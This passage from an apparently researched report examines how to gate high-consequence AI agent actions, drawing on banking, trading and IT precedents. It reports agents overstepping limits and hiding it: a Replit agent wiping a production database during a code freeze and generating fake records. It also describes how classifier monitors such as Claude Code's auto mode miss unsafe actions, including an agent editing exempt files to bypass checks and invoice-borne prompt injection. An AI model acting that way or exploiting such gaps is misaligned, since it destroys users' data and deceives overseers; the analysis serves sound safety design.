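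A gate could use such a report to assign a tier, for example by letting a command through without a proof if it changes only files that can be recreated. This works for effects that stay inside the container, but a payment has effects outside it, so the gate has to assign a payment to the proof tier based on the request alone.

Models notice such differences inconsistently on their own. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The core is 48 pairs designed to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, whether it is reversible, how much is at stake, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where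 it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

Ten models each judged every scenario five times. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which they chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and visibility to other people made almost no difference. These figures are rough because each feature was tested on three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 scenario pairs testing stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

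Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, as a deliberate counterexample. It shows that a classifier based on words can look accurate on average and still miss the feature that makes an action dangerous.

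Every model also stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action in the same situation. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when a written rule determined the right answer, the three models tested chose correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases. This supports writing the criteria down instead of leaving the model to judge which actions are dangerous.

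The timing of an action can matter as much as its target when deciding whether it needs a proof. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did*, the agent wiped a live production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, and generated fake user records to hide its mistake. An agent that runs a command has in effect already judged it acceptable, so a gate that relied on the agent's own judgement would have added little protection. The gate would have needed its own information about the freeze, the target and the backups.

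### How many calls are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an initial idea of how many of an agent's actions might need a proof. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public API, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would make about four irreversible ones.

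The figure is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude also classified each call in isolation, so a harmless-looking step towards a serious outcome, such as changing a supplier's account number, could count as reversible. Some calls were probably tests with no real effects. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to work with many repeated file edits. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the share could be very different for an accounts department's assistant.

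The 0.8% figure is the share of actions that are irreversible, which differs from the share that are high-consequence. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which usually does little harm, while leaking a password might count as reversible. With so few irreversible calls, requiring a proof for each one probably wouldn't overwhelm an ordinary agent, but the figure doesn't show how many reversible calls would also need one.

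### A decision table for the office assistant

The test above might give the following table for the assistant. Each row depends on facts the gate can look up itself.

| Action | No proof needed | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Always | Never |
| Read a file | Ordinary documents | Passwords, keys, payroll |
| Send an email | Text or unrestricted files to a few known recipients | Restricted attachments; large or unknown recipient lists |
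| Pay an invoice | Preparing a draft | Any transfer above the agreed limit |
| Delete data | A tested copy exists that the assistant can't delete | No such copy, or a freeze is in force |
| Change cloud infrastructure | A test server within budget | Production systems; security settings |
| Direct the robot | Planning a route | Any movement where a person could be |

Publishing code is a harder case for the criteria. The assistant can take the page down again, but anyone may have copied the code in the meantime, and if it contains a password, publishing it also leaks the password. Making code public therefore needs a proof, while saving it to a private store that only the team can read does not. The worst loss from publishing depends on what is in the files, not on how long they stay up.

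An administrator can reverse a permission change in seconds, but the new holder may download everything before then, so widening access belongs in the proof tier. Narrowing access is usually safe, but an assistant that removes the on-call engineer's access during a failure slows down the one person who could repair it. The gate can therefore require a proof for any change to an administrator's permissions, whether it adds or removes access.

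Deleting a log may do no immediate harm, but it does harm later if the log was the only record of a bad payment or the evidence someone needed to restore a database. In Christiano's terms, deleting it increases the latency *k* for every other action, because faults take longer to find. The assistant should have no access to the log of its own actions, but deleting old debugging output doesn't need a proof if there is a tested copy.

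Scheduling a payment for next month has no immediate effect on the balance, and the company can cancel until the due date. A gate that checks only immediate effects will class the request as harmless, even though the money will leave the account later unless someone cancels. If the company's own software sends the money, the gate can require the proof on the due date, when the ledger is current. If the bank sends it automatically, no further call passes through the gate, so the proof must accompany the scheduling request and cover what may change in the meantime, such as someone else paying the invoice first.

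### Listing the dangerous or listing the safe

A builder can list the dangerous actions in the table and allow any other action without a proof, or list the safe actions and require a proof for any action not listed.

A list of dangerous actions fails silently, because any dangerous action its writer forgot goes through unverified. The PocketOS agent's instructions included a rule of this kind. According to the agent's explanation, quoted in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, the rule covered only "git commands", which are commands for a program that tracks versions of code. The request that deleted the database wasn't a git command, so even a gate that strictly enforced the rule as quoted would have let it through.

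If a safe action is missing from a list of safe actions, the system demands an unnecessary proof, and somebody will notice. That does less harm than leaving a dangerous action off a list of dangerous ones, which is a strong reason to prefer a safe list for high-consequence actions. But its entries need as much care as those on a list of dangerous actions. If the safe list includes "make" by name alone, the agent can run it without a proof in a project whose Makefile deletes the source code. Each entry has to include the conditions that make the action safe, such as the folder it may change and a recent test of the backup.

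Treating unknown actions as dangerous also blocks harmless ones. Without evidence, Wu and colleagues' approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Giving the gate more facts would leave fewer actions unknown, but it would solve only part of the problem. An action that nobody anticipated probably has no specification, so the assistant can't prove that the action meets one.

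## Setting limits: what banking and IT operations do

The office assistant's decision table requires a proof for any transfer "above the agreed limit", but somebody has to choose the limit. Banks, stockbrokers and IT departments have long separated routine actions from ones that need a stronger check. That check may be a second password, a second employee or a cap on the firm's exposure, but it is never a mathematical proof. They still had to decide where to put the boundary, and some of their mistakes were serious enough that a court, a regulator or the company itself published an explanation.

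### Small payments

In the European Union, banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, as detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The bank must check at least two of three elements, which are something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). A successful check produces a code that the bank accepts only once.

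The elements must also be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't compromise another. An agent that holds the banking password and can read the text messages containing the codes has both elements, and the bank can no longer tell it from its owner. The builder therefore has to prevent the agent from accessing the approval channel.

A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total at most €100 or, if the bank counts payments instead, number at most five. This stops a thief from making €30 payments indefinitely. He can take at most roughly the size of a payment times the number allowed before the next check, which is the same product as Christiano's ρk.

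The exact figure depends on how one reads the rule. Both counters cover only previous payments, so on a literal reading a customer who has already spent €100 can make one more payment of €30, for a total of €130. Under the other counter, a customer who has made five payments of €30 can make a sixth, for a total of €180. The rule also joins its conditions as "a and b or c". Most programming languages group that as "(a and b) or c", which would exempt a payment of any size if at most five came before it. A human reader sees that the €30 cap must apply either way, but a verifier would enforce the condition as programmed. The builder should write out the brackets and test a payment on each side of every limit.

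The assistant's gate could copy this design by allowing unproved payments of up to £25 until they total £100, including the one it is about to make. The counter has to be in the gate and cover every agent that spends the company's money, because otherwise a new session or a second agent starts again from zero. (Harm that is harder to count than money needs other limits.)

The regulation also lets a bank move the check to an earlier step. A customer can keep a list of trusted payees, and the bank must authenticate any change to the list but may skip the check for payments to anyone on it. The same approach suits the assistant's supplier records. But the exemption has no cap on the amount, so a payment to the right supplier can still be ten times too large. The gate therefore needs the invoice rule as well.

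### Limits that depend on the fraud rate

A bank can exempt larger payments if it has little enough fraud. The European Commission set these maximum rates:

| Largest payment the bank may exempt | Fraud rate, card payments | Fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, both measured over 90 days. Money that the bank recovered still counts as fraud. For example, a bank that handles €10 million of remote credit transfers in that period can have at most €500 of fraud if it wants to exempt transfers of up to €500. It must also check each payment in real time and find no warning signs from a list that includes unusual spending, malware and a payee in a high-risk location.

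A bank whose rate rises above the maximum must tell its regulator at once. After two consecutive quarters above it, the bank must stop using the exemption in that range until it has had a quarter at or below the maximum. Auditors check the method and the figures every year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

For an agent, this suggests starting with a low limit, raising it on evidence, and writing down in advance what will lower it, before anyone has a commercial reason to keep it high. The evidence should come from the unverified tier alone. The EU's fraud rate combines exempted and authenticated payments, so low fraud among authenticated payments can offset high fraud among exempted ones, although banks must also record the breakdown.

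An AI office assistant produces far less evidence than a bank. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.005% of its irreversible actions go wrong, its owner would need to see about 60,000 of them in a row without an error. At four irreversible actions a day, the rate estimated for a busy agent from Anthropic's sample, that would take about 41 years, longer than anyone will run the same model. A good record can therefore justify a limit for small, frequent payments but not for deleting databases.

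The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved a new regulation and directive on 22 April 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the package refines strong customer authentication and repeals the directive that the 2018 regulation supplements. Formal adoption was still pending when Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* appeared that spring, and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected official publication by early summer. The 2018 figures are still useful as a design example, but a company that has to comply should check which figures now apply to it.

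### One approval for one action

Under the 2018 regulation, the customer must see the amount and the payee before approving a payment, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. It prevents malware from getting approval to send €50 to a friend and using it to send €5,000 to a thief.

A proof needs the same link to a specific payment. Otherwise the assistant could prove that a £14,000 payment to a supplier is safe, then change the account number before the money leaves, or submit the proof twice and pay the invoice twice. The gate should compare the payee, amount and invoice in the proof with those in the tool call at the moment of payment, and accept each proof only once. For a batch of payments, the European Commission requires the authentication code to be specific to the total and the payees. As worded, that rule would allow money to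 be moved from one payee to another within the batch, so a proof for a payroll run should include the amount for each payee.

For large payments, banks commonly use dual approval, in which one employee enters the payment and another must approve it before the money moves. This protects the bank against a single dishonest or careless employee. However, linking an approval to an action doesn't guarantee that the approver understands the action.

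In August 2020, Citibank used three people to make a payment on behalf of the cosmetics company Revlon. They intended to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest and move the loan's principal to an internal account. According to the trial court's findings, the bank's software required them to enter the internal account in three fields, but all three believed one field was enough. The bank sent out about $894 million instead. The software had warned them that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount.

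If three approvers each independently miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But if they share the misunderstanding that caused the error, adding approvers hardly helps. Two copies of the same language model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so using one to approve the other's payments may protect much less than it seems to. Comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due would have stopped the Revlon transfer. A gate can make that comparison for every payment, provided someone has specified where to find both figures.

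### Limits at the last step before the market

In the United States, brokers with direct access to a stock exchange must limit the orders they send. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this market access rule in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker can't give a customer control of the financial limits on that customer's own orders. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

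Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to an incomplete installation of new code on the eight servers of Knight's order router. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one server, and no procedure required a colleague to check the installation.

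The missed server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the day's orders activated it. Power Peg used to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades.

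Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated. The limit should have caught them, but it wasn't connected to the router, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff relied on a monitor that showed trades after they had happened, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Most of Knight's automatic checks ran before orders reached the router, when they were still correct.

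Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

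The assistant's gate should therefore make its final check immediately before the payment leaves, and compare the payment with the instruction that caused it. A spending limit that appears only in a policy document or on a dashboard can't block a payment. The gate also needs a way to stop all payments before anyone has found the cause of a fault. Knight's router kept sending orders while staff searched for the problem. Staff made it worse when they attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

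### Classes of change in IT operations

IT departments commonly sort changes to live systems into three classes. A standard change, such as adding a user account, is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented, pre-approved procedure. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, follows a faster procedure that may postpone some testing and paperwork until after the change.

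A standard change resembles a general safety result that the builder proves once and reuses. The emergency class is easier to abuse, because anyone in a hurry can claim an emergency. The European Commission's payment rules show one way to restrict it. Banks must give at least three months' notice of technical changes to the interface that other payment companies use. They may skip the notice in an emergency, but must document each case and show the record to the authorities on request. An assistant should not be able to declare an emergency itself.

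The security company CrowdStrike divided changes to its Falcon software into two classes. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes extensive tests for new program code, followed by a gradual release to the company's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection patterns, which counted as configuration data, went through an automatic validator but had no staged release.

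On 19 July 2024, a new pattern crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in the software. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. The new one required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing value and crashed.

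As CrowdStrike emphasises, the update was configuration data and not code, but the danger came from the program that would read it. The builder of an office assistant would make the same mistake by letting it edit any settings file without a proof, since one such file may control the company's firewall.

A formal proof could also have relied on the validator's mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 values, as the definition required. The proof could have been valid and the computers would still have crashed, because the world model was wrong. Four earlier updates of this type had worked, which increased the company's confidence, but none had tested the last field.

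CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. The company now releases these updates in stages, with monitoring before each wider release. The assistant's gate could allow a configuration change on one server and require evidence that the server still works before allowing it on the rest. This limits the damage even if the specification is wrong, but it can't help with a single large payment.

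Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a command meant to assess the capacity of the network between the company's data centres, according to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Janardhan, 2021). The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook declined to add anything to its published account, so outsiders can't tell whether formal verification would have found the bug.

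A command's purpose is therefore a poor basis for choosing its tier, even when the person or agent issuing it is honest. A bug in the gate can also make a well-chosen tier ineffective, so the gate's owner should regularly repeat the assessor's tests in a copy of the system, where they can do no damage.

### Where the precedents stop

Banks and brokers control a narrow range of actions that are easy to measure. A payment has an amount and a payee, and a share order has a price and a quantity, so a regulator can write the limit as a number. A typed command has no figure equivalent to the €30 limit. For cloud changes, the builder must choose a substitute that the gate can look up, such as the number of servers affected or the number of customers who depend on them.

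These checks also establish less than the proof in a selective scheme is meant to. Strong customer authentication, like Alice's proof that she may read Bob's file, covers whether an action is permitted, not what its consequences will be. The market access rule can keep a broker's losses within its capital, but it doesn't ensure that any particular trade is sensible.

Money is also unusually easy to return. After Citibank's mistake, a trial court ruled that some of the lenders could keep about $500 million. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court overturned the ruling, because Revlon's debt wasn't yet due and the transfer was strange enough to alert the lenders to a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022. The process was slow, but no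 court order can restore a deleted database or make a leaked file secret again. A limit that suits bank transfers may therefore be too high for an agent's other actions, even if the initial loss is the same size.

Finally, banks can tolerate some errors because the law determines who pays for them. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that, under the new EU rules, payment providers without robust fraud prevention must cover their customers' losses in full. An agent has no money to lose, so any liability has to fall on the company that runs or supplies it. This gives the company a reason to set the agent's limits carefully, but mainly for losses it could afford to repay. The warehouse robot could injure someone, so its limits should not be based on what the company could afford to pay in compensation.

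## Deciding who classifies an action

The office assistant's decision table contains judgements such as "restricted attachments" and "production systems". Somebody has to write these entries, and a person or a program has to apply them to each tool call. A mistake in either job can cause a missed classification, in which a high-consequence action lands in the unverified tier and never meets the proof requirement. There are seven main candidates for these jobs:

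| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from a lenient label | How its errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The task and its own plan, but not always the real target | A finished task, which its training may have rewarded | Only after the harm |
| A separate model | Whatever the gate passes to it | Nothing directly, but its supplier sells fewer interruptions | As misses and false alarms, which a test can count |
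| The user | What they meant, but often not the technical effect | Less waiting | As harm that they approved |
| The deploying company | Its own systems and what a loss would cost | Faster, cheaper work | As incidents, or as complaints about needless proofs |
| The tool's owner | What each operation does and whether it can undo it | More use of the tool | Across many customers at once |
| The agent's developer | How the agent behaves across customers | A product that seems more capable | In usage data that outsiders rarely see |
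| A regulator | Incidents across an industry, but few local details | Little, apart from fewer complaints from industry | Late, often after a public accident |

### The agent and a second model

The agent has the most information about its own plan, but a mistaken or manipulated agent will mislabel its actions. For example, an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can make the agent send a payment and label it low-consequence.

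A separate model may not share the fault, provided the agent can't persuade it to allow the action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a permission system called auto mode uses a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions, in place of a person approving each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, which could contain persuasive excuses, or the tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching real cases of the agent exceeding its authority. Without them, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

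The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, but the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4%. The slower check also released some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

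In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for a tool call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is partly by design. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a direct and specific request from the user overrides most blocking rules, but not the "hard" ones, such as the rule against leaking data.

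In a gate that requires proofs, the classifier should judge only an action's consequences, so that no request from the user can lower the action's tier. Even when the owner explicitly asks for a £14,000 payment, the account number can belong to a fraudster. Judging only consequences should also remove the most common cause of auto mode's misses.

### The user

Users know what they meant, but they may barely read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

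To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

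The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Another 110 commands got past both. Using both checks would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both to catch. A person reading each prompt is therefore a weaker second check than the 13.6% figure implies.

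Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product and published the result a week before making auto mode the default for several groups of customers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful. The article doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that auto mode spots obvious dangers better than an inattentive person does, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

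Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They found that how closely people check an agent's actions also varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn against inferring a stable preference from repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue. If a gate's tiers were based on past approvals, its rules could reflect that fatigue too.

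Users might do better if they set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model escalated, which included all seven overreaching actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

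People who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action themselves and 54% for those who had the model's help. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-setters and those who reviewed each action themselves remained statistically reliable. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked overreaching actions and no others, but only 10 of the 35 rule-setters did so. The rule-setters felt no less in control than the other groups.

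This was a simulation with no real money or data at stake, and Yan can't tell why the rule-setters approved more. The group with the model's help is the most relevant to a proof requirement, because people in it still approved 46% of the overreach cases even though the model had escalated all of them. Even perfect classification achieves little if a person can then approve the action with a click, which is an argument for requiring a proof at that point instead.

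### Why reported miss rates range from 7% to 81%

Outsiders have also red-teamed auto mode, meaning they attacked it to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot campaign that included injecting failures into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier by giving it more information about its environment, and Apollo then retested it.

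Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The miss rate for shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were synthetic and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

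*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent stress test of auto mode. The test used 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many were vague about the target, and each environment also contained similar targets that the agent had no permission to touch. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe changes, a miss rate of 81%.

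Much of the difference comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without classification, because programmers can normally review and reverse such edits. But the test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead. Of the 93 changes the agent made through exempt edits, 51 were unsafe. Wu and colleagues, who used a later version of Claude Code, describe the same exemption.

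Even among the 160 changes the classifier did evaluate, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). These cases were harder than the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. Deleting a branch looks the same whether the branch belongs to the user or to a colleague, and the classifier receives no tool results that could show who owns it. Ji and colleagues also ran their test in April 2026, before Anthropic reported the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks.

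Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used such different actions. Their test also has weaknesses: it used one model, one run per request and simulated command-line tools, and another language model judged which changes were unsafe. A human checker agreed with that model's labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and reversing the six disputed labels moved the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

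Other systems vary just as widely. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert an agent. The methods missed between 3.9% and 47.5% of risky cases and wrongly flagged between 36.7% and 89.8% of harmless ones. The paper's own method did best on both measures, so this is another comparison by an interested party. Miss rates depend on the actions tested, so the builder of the office assistant would need to measure them on the assistant's own calls.

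### How a classifier limits the guarantee

High-consequence actions are rare, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 calls, of which 80 are high-consequence, and the classifier catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches about 71, misses about 9 and raises 496 false alarms, so about one flagged call in eight is high-consequence. At 500 calls a day, the assistant would make a high-consequence call without a proof about once every two days, and would have to prove about 25 calls a day unnecessarily.

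These inputs are illustrative. The 80 calls come from Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the 89% comes from planted commands, and the 5% is an assumption. The published rates would give very different results for the same 10,000 calls:

| Source of the rates | Missed, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 9,920 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick check only | 5 | 843 |
| Anthropic, both checks | 14 | 40 |
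| Ji and colleagues, evaluated changes | 56 | 3,164 |
| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, its own method | 3 | 3,639 |

A false alarm does less harm here than when a person has to respond, because the assistant may be able to supply the proof automatically. This favours a stricter setting, such as using Anthropic's quick check without the slower one. But a false alarm on an action that has no specification blocks useful work.

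A missed action never reaches the verifier, so the quality of the proof makes no difference to it. Let q be the probability that the classifier sends a harmful high-consequence action to the proof tier, and e the probability that the action gets through the proof requirement anyway. The probability that it goes ahead is then:

(1 − q) + q·e

This risk can't be lower than 1 − q, so the classifier's reliability limits the guarantee. If q is 0.89, the risk is 11.9% when e is 1% and 11.0% when e is 0.01%. Making the proof step a hundred times more reliable therefore lowers the risk by less than one percentage point.

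The cap is lower still if the agent can try again. Auto mode lets a blocked agent look for another approach, and hands control to a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. If each harmful attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, but an agent under an attacker's control could choose variations that are more likely to pass.

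A fixed rule over typed actions avoids this cap for the actions it covers. It reads recorded fields and might, for example, send every deletion of a production volume to the proof tier. It classifies the same recorded action the same way every time, whatever the agent writes, and the builder can prove that it covers every request of that type, much as Moon and Varshney did for their framework's policy. Anyone who finds an error can reproduce it and fix it for all later calls.

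Unlike the classifier, the rule can't interpret text, so it can't recognise the payroll file in an attachment called "notes" unless another system has already labelled the file. An attacker who finds a gap in the rule can also use it every time until someone closes it.

Fixed rules over the text of a command are much weaker. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires approval for any command beginning with "git push", which publishes code changes. The rule misses the same operation when the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A typed "push" action has no such variants, because the gate's code builds the command from the action's fields.

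The builder can use both by letting the fixed rule set the minimum tier and allowing the model only to raise it. The model might then require a proof for an oddly worded email, but it could not exempt a payment that the rule had caught. The guarantee would cover only the actions the rule catches, though the model might catch others.

### Classification by an interested party

The company, the tool's owner, the agent's developer and the regulator mostly write rules instead of classifying individual calls. The company knows which of its databases is live and would bear much of the loss if the assistant deleted it. But it saves money when the assistant works without interruption, and may give less weight to other people's losses.

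The tool's owner often knows things that its customers don't, as Railway's staff did about deletions through its API. But a tool that demands fewer checks is easier to sell. Yan also tested a model that labels tools from the names, descriptions and input formats supplied by their owners. In a simulation that banned one category of action at a time, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Sending uncertain cases to the user would have reduced that to 11%. The test used ordinary descriptions, and no central authority checks that owners describe their tools honestly.

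The agent's developer can compare behaviour across many customers, but it also sells the agent. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This shows the commercial value of interrupting users less, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's labels are too lenient. A regulator has no commercial interest in fewer interruptions and can set a payment limit in euros for everybody, but it can't know which folder holds a particular company's payroll.

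Boeing's hazard rating for the 737 MAX shows how badly classification by an interested party can go. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In aircraft certification, the severity rating of a possible failure determines how much analysis and protection it needs. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor could trigger.

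Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, because it wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

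A low rating leads to less analysis, which makes an error in the rating harder to find. A company would repeat Boeing's mistake if it exempted the warehouse robot from the proof requirement because it assumed staff could always press the stop button. Boeing also more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, but the rating stayed the same. A tool's tier should therefore lapse whenever its owner changes what the tool can do.

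The European Union's AI Act also relies on self-assessment. Under Article 6, AI systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring normally count as high-risk. But the provider, the company that places the system on the market, may exempt it by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people. They must document their assessment before release and give it to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

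The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how honestly providers use the exemption. The European Commission's original proposal would also have abolished the duty to register exempted systems in a public database, and providers would need to check the final text to see whether that duty remains.

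### Comparing the remedies

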